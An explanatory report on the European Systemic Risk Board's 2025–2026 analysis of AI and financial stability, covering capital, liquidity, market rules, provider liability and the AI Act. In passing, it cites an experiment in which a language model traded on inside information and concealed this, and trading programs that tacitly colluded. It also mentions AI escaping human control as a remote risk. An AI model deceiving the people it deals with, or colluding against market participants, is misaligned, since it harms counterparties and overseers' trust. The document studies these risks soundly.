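# The European Systemic Risk Board's Policy Proposals on Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability

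## What the ESRB is and how it thinks AI could destabilise finance

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the European Union body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. EU legislators created it in 2010, after the global financial crisis, and based it in Frankfurt. It works on macroprudential policy, the rules and tools for keeping the whole system stable. Microprudential supervisors oversee individual firms, but a bank that looks sound to its supervisor can still add to a risk that is visible only across hundreds of banks.

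The ESRB's founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the term more broadly, to cover major accidents and harm to public health and democratic processes.

### Who sits on it and what it can do

The President of the European Central Bank (ECB), currently Christine Lagarde, chairs the ESRB. A General Board makes its decisions. The board's voting members are the ECB's President and Vice-President, the heads of the national central banks, a representative of the European Commission, the leaders of the ESRB's two advisory committees, and the chairs of the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. National supervisors attend without a vote. No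 member may hold a post in the financial industry or in a member state's central government.

Most of these people have considerable power in their home institutions, but the ESRB itself has very little. It cannot write rules, fine banks or give orders. It has two main instruments.

A recommendation sets out remedial action with a deadline, and the General Board needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt one. Under Article 17 of the regulation, recipients must report what they have done in response and justify any inaction. If the ESRB finds the response inadequate, it informs the European Parliament and the Council. If the recommendation is public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present that finding.

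A warning identifies a significant risk. A simple majority can adopt it, but making it public requires a two-thirds majority. The ESRB monitors what happens afterwards, but Article 17 does not require the recipients of a warning to act or explain themselves. The regulation lists public bodies as the recipients of warnings and recommendations: the Union, member states, supervisors, and the authorities that wind up failing banks. It does not list banks or AI companies.

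The ESRB chose a warning for frontier AI, but it also issues recommendations, which are stronger. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it issued one in the year to March 2026 on stablecoins (crypto-assets pegged to a currency) that companies issue jointly inside and outside the EU. It asked the Commission either to treat such schemes as impermissible or to build safeguards.

### Three documents of unequal authority

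*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest account of AI. Two of its four authors are academics in the United States and two work at the ESRB. The report appeared in December 2025 under the name of the Advisory Scientific Committee (ASC), the ESRB's panel of mainly academic advisers. The General Board discussed the text that September and authorised its publication, which does not amount to adopting it (ESRB, *Outcomes of the 59th General Board meeting*, 2025). According to a notice at the back, the views are those of the authors and should not be treated as ESRB warnings or recommendations.

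The ESRB's General Board adopted the *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) on 25 June 2026 and published it on 7 July. It also approved the publication of an analytical note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), which sets out the reasoning behind the warning but is not itself a warning or a recommendation. Both texts deal with cyberattacks, so the Board has formally backed only that part of the subject. The wider theory of how AI could destabilise finance, which the rest of this section describes, rests on the advisers' authority.

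### Five sources of systemic risk and eleven features of AI

Cecchetti and colleagues start from the premise that economists already know where financial systems break. They list five sources of systemic risk and then ask which properties of AI press on each. The five are:

- *Liquidity mismatch.* An institution owes money it may have to repay at once and holds assets it cannot sell quickly, as when a bank funds long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw today.
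- *Common exposure.* Many institutions stand to lose from the same event, such as a wave of mortgage defaults.
- *Interconnectedness.* Institutions have claims on one another, so that when one defaults, its lenders take losses and may fail to pay their own lenders.
- *Lack of substitutes.* A critical service has very few suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down millions of Windows computers, and technicians had to repair them by hand.
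- *Leverage.* An institution runs on debt and has little money of its own. A fund with €10 of its own and €90 of borrowed money loses half of its own when its assets fall by 5%.

The ESRB pairs liquidity mismatch with a less familiar idea, information sensitivity. Depositors do not normally study their bank's accounts, because they assume their deposits are safe. When news gives them a reason to look, they all look at once, and they all want to withdraw their money.

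The first of the eleven AI features listed is the difficulty of monitoring. Developers may not have an accurate picture of their own systems, users may not know whether an AI agent is doing what they intended, and authorities may be unable to check either. Exposures can then build up unnoticed, including indirect exposures through a client's own clients.

Concentration is another risk. Thousands of companies use AI that ultimately comes from a handful of providers, and one estimate cited in the paper gives ChatGPT more than 60% of generative AI subscriptions. If a provider suffers a ransomware attack or runs out of money, all its customers are affected at once, and switching to another provider is expensive.

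Model uniformity is a separate concern because several providers could train near-identical models on the same data. The worry is that institutions will make the same mistake at the same time. According to the paper, finance already had this problem before AI because risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four suppliers hold more than half the market for financial risk management systems.

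Excessive trust in AI grows in good times. When a model beats human judgement on one task, its users are tempted to give it others on which it hasn't been tested. The paper cites 2024 work by Klingbeil and colleagues, who found that people followed advice they knew came from an AI even when it conflicted with the information in front of them and with their own interests. Such trust is also easily lost, since other research cited in the paper finds that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's.

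The fifth feature is speed. High-speed trading has already produced flash crashes, including one in US stock index futures on 6 May 2010. Their effects have so far been small, with prices recovering quickly and few institutions hurt. The concern is that AI will bring similar reaction times to parts of finance that still operate at human speed.

The remaining six are opacity and concealment, malicious use, hallucinations and misinformation, dependence on historical data, untested legal status, and inscrutability. The list also includes two that may never materialise: a self-aware AI that escapes human control, and a society so reliant on AI that people can no longer do the work themselves.

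A grid sets the features against the sources, with a cell shaded where the authors see a link. Monitoring difficulty is linked to all five sources, concentration and uniformity to four each, and legal status and inscrutability to one each. The shading is not based on measurement, and the authors state that they are not judging intensity and that a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four.

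That caution is missing from the executive summary and the press release. The summary, which Google's NotebookLM drafted and the authors edited extensively, lists the features "in order of importance". The press release, the ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), identifies the top five as those that "might significantly amplify" systemic risk. The grid supports neither phrase. Malicious use is only seventh on the list, yet about half a year later the General Board issued a formal warning about AI-driven cyberattacks.

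### From a shared flaw to a fire sale

The links matter most when they form a chain. The authors describe the parts of the following example in different places, and the funds and figures are invented.

1. Twenty investment funds use trading agents built on one underlying model. Its training data contain few crashes, so it rates a class of corporate bonds as safer than they are.
2. The funds buy the same bonds. Because the estimated risk is low, they borrow to buy more. Each fund looks prudent on its own.
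3. Someone discovers the flaw. Nothing has happened to the companies that issued the bonds, but lenders who never needed to ask what the funds were holding now ask all at once. The authors stress this point: a run can start when information about a rare disaster arrives, without the disaster itself.
4. Lenders refuse to renew short-term loans and investors want their money back. The funds have to sell at whatever price they can get, which is what economists call a fire sale. The likeliest buyers are other funds of the same kind, and they are selling too.
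5. Prices fall by 5%. A fund that held €100 of bonds against €90 of debt now has €95 of bonds and €5 of its own money. To get back to its old ratio of ten to one, it must sell €45 of bonds, nearly half of what it has left. That pushes the price down again for everyone.
6. Banks and insurers that never touched the model but own the same bonds take losses as well. If software does the selling, all this may happen before anyone can step in.

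Steps 3 to 6 describe an old and well-documented pattern, seen in much of the 2008 crisis. The weak point is the move from step 1 to step 2. Cecchetti and colleagues offer no evidence that institutions with the same underlying model end up in the same positions, and they might not always do so, since firms can adapt a model with their own data and give it different objectives. They mention the opposing view, that AI could make markets more efficient because it processes information better than people do, and reject it because it assumes perfect markets. But an imperfect market could still herd less with AI than without it. Their examples of textbooks and risk software make herding plausible but don't show how much AI would add to it.

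### How much AI European finance uses

The chain also depends on institutions letting AI choose what to buy. For banks, the ASC report relies on a European Banking Authority questionnaire from spring 2023 that covered 85 EU banks. Most were neither using AI for the listed purposes nor planning to in the short term. Those that did favoured decision trees and regression, and very few reported using language models. The report warns that a survey this old is unlikely to reflect the situation in autumn 2025, but adds that the Authority's 2024 data looked similar. AI use was more common among insurers. In 2024, half of those that answered the EU insurance authority's survey used it in non-life insurance and 24% in life insurance.

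The figures from autumn 2026 are much higher. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), reporting on a speech by Lagarde, said that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI. These are the larger banks, which the ECB supervises directly. Seven in ten EU securities market firms expected to invest more in AI. A growth rate can't be calculated from the 2023 and 2026 figures, because the 2023 survey sampled a different group of banks and asked about each purpose separately. But the ASC report's description of banks' adoption as "only partial" no longer fits the large ones.

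The fire-sale chain depends more on how banks use AI than on how many use it. Lagarde said that most current uses involve limited autonomy, and that AI agents are beginning to take on more discretion, including in trading strategies. A bank whose staff use a chatbot to summarise documents is among the nine in ten that use AI, but it contributes nothing to step 2, though it does depend on a provider. Cecchetti and colleagues cite 2025 findings by the EU securities authority that asset managers used AI mainly to support human decisions, and that the few funds that advertised their use of AI did no better or worse than their peers. Dependence on a few suppliers has therefore probably spread faster than synchronised trading.

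### From risk to a reason for intervening

Risk alone does not justify regulation, since taking risks is much of what finance is for. Economists usually look for a market failure, where free competition allocates goods or services inefficiently. The authors therefore map their eleven features against three market failures in a second grid.

Imperfect competition follows from costs. Training GPT-4 or Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost more than $100 million each, while serving one more customer appears to be cheap, so a few large firms can dominate and their customers may have no alternative supplier. Information asymmetry, where one party knows much more than the other, is the most widespread failure by the authors' count, linked to eight of the eleven features. For example, a bank cannot fully verify its supplier's model, and neither can the bank's supervisor. Bounded rationality means that people with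 limited time and knowledge settle for a decision that seems good enough. They may accept a fluent but false answer, or forget how heavily a model relies on past data.

Governments usually address market power with competition policy, and poor information with consumer protection and transparency rules. The authors want both, but consider them insufficient because they mostly protect individuals. Some systemic risks, such as those from interconnections, leverage or asset bubbles, need not stem from a market failure, and the authors admit that these are harder to regulate. They therefore also call for changes to financial regulation and supervision, aimed at the institutions that use AI because financial authorities have no power over its providers.

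The text explaining the second grid does not discuss model uniformity, where the fire-sale chain begins. The authors' reasoning can be extended to it, though, because they trace systemic risk to externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in a decision. A bank that picks the best model on the market keeps the whole benefit but bears only a small part of the cost of making the system more uniform. Nobody has deceived or overcharged the bank, and its choice is already the right one for itself, so better disclosure would not change that choice, but a requirement to pay for the shared risk might.

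## The case for adjusting existing capital, liquidity and market rules

The law requires banks to fund some of their business with their owners' money, which makes them bear part of the risk they create. Cecchetti and colleagues want to build on such rules. They argue that existing tools are "likely sufficient" to keep the financial system resilient as AI spreads, though authorities may have to recalibrate them. In a January 2026 policy note, they call adjusting capital and liquidity requirements "the most pressing task".

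Capital, liquidity and market rules are attractive because they don't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. A bank with enough capital survives a €1 billion loss whether a rogue trader, a bad mortgage book or a faulty model caused it. To stop the loss at its source, a regulator would have to know which model was going to fail, which is difficult because AI models are hard to inspect.

Historical evidence gives this view some support. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York examined more than 3,000 US bank runs between 1863 and 1934 and found that the runs did economic damage mainly where banks were already weak (reported in Benzinga, 2026). If the same is true of runs that AI speeds up, strong balance sheets matter more than whatever sets off the panic. But depositors in that period had to queue at a branch, which gave banks time to show that they were sound.

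Cecchetti and colleagues write that provider concentration, model uniformity and a possible rise in cyberattacks may need fundamental changes beyond the current framework. This is a large reservation, and it means "likely sufficient" applies best to old risks that AI makes larger. The report also gives no figure for any new requirement, so nobody can yet check its claim that recalibration would be enough.

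### Capital

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as cyberattacks. It includes the risk of losses from a faulty AI system, and Cecchetti and colleagues want the capital requirement to account for these losses.

Since January 2025, EU banks have calculated their capital requirement for operational risk from a "business indicator", which measures their volume of business. The indicator is roughly a three-year average of income from interest, fees and trading, with some expenses counted where they exceed the matching income. A bank needs capital equal to 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of the rest.

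A bank with an indicator of €10 billion needs €1.47 billion, made up of €0.12 billion for the first €1 billion and €1.35 billion for the other €9 billion. Suppose the bank now lets an AI agent approve payments.

- The next day, the requirement is still €1.47 billion.
- If the bank saves on wages, nothing changes, because wages are not part of the indicator.
- If the agent brings in €200 million a year in extra fees, the requirement eventually rises by €30 million. It would rise by the same amount if the fees came from a new branch.
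- If the agent makes a mistake that costs €600 million, the loss can count as an operating expense. Averaged over three years, it adds at most €200 million to the indicator and €30 million to the requirement, and then it drops out.

The international Basel standard lets countries scale the requirement by each bank's record of losses, but EU legislators chose not to. Past AI losses therefore barely affect the requirement, and possible future losses don't affect it at all. Legislators could raise the percentages, but adding one percentage point to the middle slice would increase this bank's requirement by €90 million whether or not it used AI.

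Pillar 2, the extra requirement that a supervisor sets for one bank after reviewing its risks, is better suited to addressing risks from a bank's use of AI. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest add-ons for banks whose use or oversight of AI is imprudent. Supervisors can impose these under current law. For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets (assets counted according to how risky they are), an add-on of 0.25% would require €250 million more capital.

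But when the EU revised that law in 2019, it confined Pillar 2 to the risks of the individual bank. If twenty banks use the same well-tested model and each oversees it carefully, none is imprudent, so the supervisor has no grounds for a capital add-on even if the banks are fragile as a group. Cecchetti and colleagues list surcharges for systemic risk among the existing tools but do not explain how to apply one to a shared model.

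The authors also think the limits on large exposures may need adjusting, because AI could concentrate exposures and could also help banks manage them. An exposure is the money a bank would lose if a client defaulted. A bank's exposure to one client, or to a group of connected clients, may not normally exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the part that absorbs losses first. A bank that pays €20 million a year for the model behind all its credit decisions has almost no exposure to the model's provider, so a tighter limit would not reduce its dependence on that provider.

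Capital can slow a fire sale, although it does not make models more diverse either. In the earlier example, a fund with €10 of its own money behind €100 of bonds had to sell €45 of bonds after prices fell by 5%. If the fund had started with €20 of its own money and €80 of debt, the same fall would leave it with €95 of bonds and €15 of its own money, and it would have to sell only €20 of bonds to return to its old ratio of five to one. This is probably the best argument for recalibration, since more capital can limit forced sales even if the models remain identical. However, bank capital requirements do not apply to investment funds, and the EU's macroprudential framework for non-banks was still under development when the report appeared.

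### Liquidity

The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through 30 days of stress. EU rules set the share of each type of deposit that the bank must assume customers will withdraw. The usual share is 5% for insured household deposits that meet a test of stability.

Leaving everything else aside, a bank with €100 billion of these deposits must hold €5 billion of liquid assets. If customers withdraw 20%, the bank must pay out €20 billion and is €15 billion short. If it can sell other assets only at a 5% discount, it must sell about €15.8 billion of them to cover the shortfall, and the €0.8 billion loss reduces its capital.

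An assumed outflow of 20% would close the gap, but the bank would have to shift €15 billion from loans into liquid assets. If those assets earn one percentage point less than the loans, this would cost the bank €150 million a year. Whether the cost is justified depends on how likely such an outflow is, which Cecchetti and colleagues do not estimate.

The liquidity coverage ratio also doesn't account for how quickly money leaves within its 30-day window. Expected outflows of €20 billion lead to the same requirement whether they take four weeks or a few days. At Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*). That was about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next morning. At the same pace, a bank with €100 billion of deposits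 would lose about €25 billion on the first day and more than €80 billion over two days.

The comparison with insured savers is not quite fair, because more than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. The EU rule generally assumes that companies will withdraw 40% of their ordinary uninsured deposits, so a bank with €100 billion of these deposits would need €40 billion of liquid assets. That would have covered the first day of such a run but not the second.

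AI could make insured deposits less stable too. An essay in Fintech Takes describes agents that would access customers' bank accounts through open-finance interfaces and carry out instructions in ordinary language. Such an agent might move insured savings overnight because another bank paid more, whereas the 5% outflow rate is based on most customers leaving their money where it is. The EU rule already treats some features, such as an internet-only account or an unusually high interest rate, as signs that money may leave quickly, and certain combinations raise the assumed outflow to between 10% and 20%. Regulators could add a feature to that list for accounts that software can empty without asking the owner, which would cost banks less than a higher rate for every deposit.

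### Would AI depositors run?

Fu and colleagues tested language models as depositors in a simulated bank. In each run of twelve rounds, fifteen copies of one model held deposits. The bank could survive if enough of them kept their money in, but once its cash ran out it sold assets at a discount to meet withdrawals, so each withdrawal left it weaker. Across five runs with each of seven models, the bank failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%). It failed every time with four of the models and never with DeepSeek's, though DeepSeek's model failed in all five runs of a similar game about renewing loans. When depositors could form a coalition and bind themselves to stay, the failure rate fell to 26%.

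The 77% figure is not a forecast, because Fu and colleagues chose settings that made failure likely unless depositors coordinated. They also included no deposit insurance, used one model for all fifteen depositors and had no human players for comparison.

How AI investors behave also depends on the kind of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Q-learning, a method in which a program repeats a task and records which action works best in each situation. The Q-learning investors coordinated well but were prone to extreme, run-like behaviour. The language-model investors took part in runs less often, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

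Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, used a language model to simulate human depositors who read one another's posts. Better-connected depositors ran sooner and faster even when the bank's finances were the same. The paper also cites payments research that found that a small number of large depositors drove run-like outflows at 22 US banks in March 2023. This suggests raising the assumed outflow first for concentrated, uninsured deposits, with or without AI. None of these experiments gives regulators a percentage to use in the ratio.

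### Central bank lending

If a run is too large for any realistic liquidity requirement to cover, a solvent bank has to borrow from the central bank against collateral. Silicon Valley Bank could not move its collateral to the Federal Reserve quickly enough. Cecchetti and colleagues ask whether lending facilities can meet sudden needs much faster and for more kinds of institution. They point to the Bank of England, which opened a facility for non-banks in January 2025.

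They add that authorities might use AI to manage these facilities at intervals too short for people to handle. The closest evidence is an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. Finextra reported that ChatGPT's reasoning model carried out key cash-management tasks in a simulated payment system without special training. But a central bank also has to judge whether the borrower is solvent, which is much harder than managing a queue of payments. A more conventional remedy would be to make banks lodge and test their collateral in advance, so that officials have only one decision left to make when a bank needs to borrow.

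### Do AI traders move together?

The case for stronger market rules depends partly on whether AI traders act alike. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found less herding among language models than among people. They used language models to repeat an experiment first run with 32 finance professionals. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades and chooses whether to buy, sell or wait. Traders herd when they follow the crowd regardless of their own hint.

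In the simpler version of the game, four language models followed their hints 61% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the other version, where earlier trades held useful information that the price did not yet fully reflect, the models followed their hints 97% of the time and the professionals 51%. The models never herded, while the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions in the simpler version and 6% in the other.

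This was partly a failure of reasoning. Following the crowd was sometimes the profitable choice in the second version, but the models missed this because they neglected the trading history. Hansen and Lee (2026) reported at a conference the ESRB co-hosted in June that models given guidance on maximising profit herded in 47% of decisions. A bank would presumably give its trading system similar guidance. The models also shared a weakness in handling colour. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, the share of rational decisions fell from 99% to 51%.

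Hansen and Lee's experiment gave each trader a separate hint. Firms that feed the same news into the same model would lack that independence, and Hansen and Lee say they did not study uniform models. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found that language models priced an asset close to its true value, with only muted bubbles, but varied less in strategy than people do. Markets could therefore become calmer while traders' strategies become more alike.

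Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the uniformity. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explained. The remainders were more alike among more capable models, and having the same provider made no significant difference. If each remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between traders is ρ, the variance of the average across N traders is

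(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of traders, N, grows, the variance falls towards ρσ², the part the models have in common. This part was 0.010 in the data, against 0.021 for a single model, so even an unlimited number of traders would cancel only about half of the variance. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models.

They then simulated a market in one asset. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed the true value more closely. The result reversed when every model received the same market comments, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Random traders do not read comments, so the test does not show that people would have done better.

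Together, these experiments suggest that ordinary bubbles would be less common, but errors would be worse when many firms rely on the same false information. Regulators could then mistake a run of calm years for proof that the rules were strict enough.

### Circuit breakers

EU law requires trading venues to be able to halt trading when a price moves sharply. Cecchetti and colleagues expect widespread AI trading to require halts that cover more of the market and occur more often, perhaps with AI deciding when to trigger them. The halts are meant to give people time to find out what is happening when software reacts faster than they can.

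The evidence on trading halts is mixed. The report cites a 2020 study of EU regulatory data by Guillaumie and colleagues, which found that halts reduce volatility once they take effect. It also cites 2024 work by Chen and colleagues, who found that volatility rises steeply as a price nears the threshold for a halt, because traders hurry to get out before trading stops. Something similar happened in China in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in its main share index and a full-day closure after 7%. Both took effect on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities then suspended the system. AI traders that can estimate the distance to a threshold might try to get out sooner.

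Cecchetti and colleagues also warn that a badly designed halt could push trading into other jurisdictions. A more basic limit for the fire-sale chain is that many corporate bonds trade through private deals with dealers, where an exchange's halt does not apply. A halt also does not stop lenders from demanding their money back, so a fund may need cash just when it cannot sell.

### Insider trading and collusion

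EU market-abuse law forbids trading on inside information and manipulating prices. Cecchetti and colleagues want regulators to review how AI affects the definition of insider trading and who is responsible for it. They cite an experiment in which a language model traded on inside information and hid this from the people it dealt with. The ban already applies to companies, so a firm could not easily avoid liability by blaming its software. Proving who possessed and used the information would be harder if a model had picked it up from a document no employee had read.

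Collusion exposes a wider gap in existing rules. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates well-informed traders that learn by trial and error. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes an endlessly repeated trading game in which Q-learning programs play until their behaviour settles. The programs earned profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent.

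The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains the two ways this happened. In some markets, the programs learned to punish any trader that competed harder. That worked only when prices were not too efficient and the traders' information advantage was not too large. In other markets, the programs shared the same learning bias and all traded too cautiously on what they knew, even when prices were efficient.

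Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so programs that have made no agreement cannot collude. This is right about the word and probably about the law, since EU competition law also requires an agreement or concerted practice. But it does not answer the economic finding, because other traders face worse prices with or without an agreement. An amended law could forbid programs from punishing competitors, but it is hard to see what conduct it would forbid where programs merely share a bias.

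### Labels

Cecchetti and colleagues also propose visible labels that state when and how a financial product uses AI. They have in mind investment funds with AI-driven strategies, market-makers that rely heavily on AI, and insurers that use it to set prices. The labels would address customers' poor information and excessive trust.

Customers would probably learn little from AI labels on funds. Asset managers mostly use AI to support human decisions, so a strict label would cover very few funds, while a loose one would soon cover almost all of them.

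The larger problem for financial stability is that funds' labels do not show whether they depend on the same model. Ross and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring firms to disclose where their models come from, but they find that models from different companies can behave alike, so disclosure would not be enough. They also call for audits of correlation across many models, which supervisors could carry out by giving the models the same scenarios and comparing their trades.

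## The case for making AI providers answerable, and how far EU law already reaches

By comparing many models' trades, supervisors would learn how alike the models are, but they would gain no power over the companies that build them. Cecchetti and colleagues say that regulating AI providers is beyond the scope of the EU's macroprudential authorities. The providers are not financial institutions, and most are headquartered outside the EU, which makes it harder to apply European rules on concentration or model uniformity to them.

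The authors still want providers to carry part of the risk. They also underestimate how far existing EU law reaches. The AI Act applies to foreign model developers, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets EU authorities oversee the technology suppliers that matter most to finance.

### Many institutions, few suppliers

Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026) examined this dependence for the ECB. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that institutions can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks. If one bank uses a model to score borrowers and another uses it to detect fraud, an outage at the provider stops both tasks. Unlike the fire-sale chain, this doesn't require the two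 banks to make the same decision.

Banks are also exposed through borrowers whose businesses AI is changing. About 20% of EU enterprises used some form of AI in 2025, roughly 6.5 percentage points more than the year before.

The study makes a good case that the shared dependence exists, but its size is still unclear. The study notes that the surveys it uses differ in their definitions and questions, and it calls for better data on AI use. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's Vice-President, Boris Vujčić, mentions "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" but does not quantify it.

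The evidence is firmer for technology suppliers in general. The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades, are under pressure to use more than one cloud company, according to *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026). Diversifying is harder with AI, because the models a bank buys from two developers may both run in the same company's data centres.

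Competition policy could make it easier to switch suppliers. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, described a draft plan to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms. Even if the plan succeeds, rivals will need years to grow, so it won't help a bank whose supplier fails in the meantime.

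### Making providers share the losses

Cecchetti and colleagues suggest "skin-in-the-game" requirements, which would give AI providers a financial stake in how their systems perform. They point out that lenders ask mortgage borrowers for collateral, and investors expect hedge fund managers to put most of their own wealth into their funds. A provider that stood to lose money would presumably test its models more carefully and be more reluctant to recommend them for unsuitable tasks.

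The report does not estimate how much money is at stake. In a hypothetical case, a bank pays €20 million a year for a model that scores its borrowers, and loses €600 million because the scores are wrong. If the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, the provider pays at most €20 million.

EU law on securitisation, the bundling of loans into securities for sale, offers a possible benchmark for the provider's share of losses. Whoever creates the securities must normally keep at least 5% of the risk. At that rate, the provider would owe €30 million if one bank lost €600 million. If fifty banks using the model each lost that much, it would owe €1.5 billion, more than the €1 billion a year it earns from them.

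A stake large enough to change a provider's behaviour could therefore bankrupt it in a crisis, and the fifty banks would then lose the service as well as the money. Legislators could require providers to set funds aside in advance, but large companies would find that easier than new competitors, so the rule might increase concentration. Making providers share in losses would also do little to reduce uniformity, because it encourages them to make their models more accurate without encouraging them to make those models different from their rivals'.

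The proposal also lacks a legal basis. Cecchetti and colleagues describe these requirements as potential macroprudential tools, but they also explain that macroprudential authorities cannot regulate the providers, so legislators would have to act. They could place the duty on banks, since DORA already prescribes terms that financial institutions must include in their technology contracts. A compulsory loss-sharing clause could bind a provider in California without giving any European authority power over it.

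The authors name clear legal responsibility for AI's harmful outcomes as a precondition, but EU law does not yet provide it for a bank's losses. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software but compensates only individuals, for injury and for damage to private property or data. A bank that loses money on bad loans has to rely on its contract or on national law. It would also have to show that the model caused the loss, even though its own staff chose the data, set the lending limits and approved the loans.

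Providers facing such claims would want insurance. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that insurers could then accumulate large, concentrated risks outside the traditional financial system. Suppose an insurer covers 100 banks, each with a 1% chance per year of losing €100 million to an AI error. Claims average €100 million a year. If the errors are independent, more than five banks will claim in only about one year in 2,000, so €500 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's claims. If all the banks use the same model and it fails at all of them at once, claims still average €100 million a year, but the insurer owes €10 billion once a century on average.

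Something similar happened when the American insurer AIG sold protection on mortgage securities to many banks before 2008 and then needed a government rescue. Insurance would also weaken the incentive the stake was meant to create, unless the provider had to bear part of each loss.

### Requiring users to understand the risks

The second proposal, "level of sophistication" requirements, would make institutions that use AI show that they understand the risks they are taking. Cecchetti and colleagues compare this with the "fit-and-proper" checks in which supervisors assess whether a bank's managers have suitable knowledge, experience and character.

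This proposal is easier to put into law because supervisors already have power over banks, and DORA already requires board members to keep their knowledge of technology risk up to date. But the report does not explain what an institution would have to demonstrate. A useful test might be whether the bank knows which decisions depend on a model and can carry on for a week without it. A test based on technical staff would favour the largest banks and might push small ones towards ready-made products from the same few suppliers. Even expert staff could not inspect a model whose developer keeps the details secret.

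In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed removing the AI Act's requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI. Public authorities would instead have a duty to encourage such knowledge.

### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act has separate rules for particular uses of AI and for general-purpose models. It classes two uses in finance as high-risk: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Trading, fund management and lending to companies are not classed as high-risk, so these rules don't apply to any step of the fire-sale chain.

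Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the businesses that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Further duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learned from. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. With 400 billion parameters it would come to 3.6 × 10²⁵, well over it. The Commission can also designate models below the line. Developers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the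 models from theft.

The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of a single powerful model, whereas the ESRB's founding law ties it to disruption in the financial system. A small credit-scoring model that every bank in Europe used could therefore threaten the financial system while falling far below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Act's strictest rules for models would apply to a huge model even if no bank used it and it might matter little to financial stability.

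The two meanings of systemic risk overlap on cyberattacks. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists four systemic risks: help with cyberattacks; help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The ESRB's July 2026 note on frontier AI says the Act applies to developers wherever they are based, once they place a model on the EU market or its output is used there. The ESRB thinks that interpreting and enforcing the Act could address some of its concerns. That is plausible for cyberattacks, but the Code's four risks do not include banks all making the same trade.

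The Code makes developers answerable to the Commission, but it does not compensate a bank for its losses. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission department in charge of digital policy, explains that a developer must decide who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each systemic risk, and must give those people money, information and computing power. The Commission therefore knows whom to question about each risk.

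The Act's rules take effect in stages, and EU legislators have changed some of the dates. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 as part of a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus, largely because technical standards were not ready. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists the revised timelines among the developments of the third quarter of 2026. For finance, the main dates are:

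- *2 August 2025.* Duties on new general-purpose models began.
- *2 August 2026.* The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- *2 August 2027.* Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply.
- *2 December 2027.* The rules on credit scoring and insurance pricing apply, sixteen months later than first planned.

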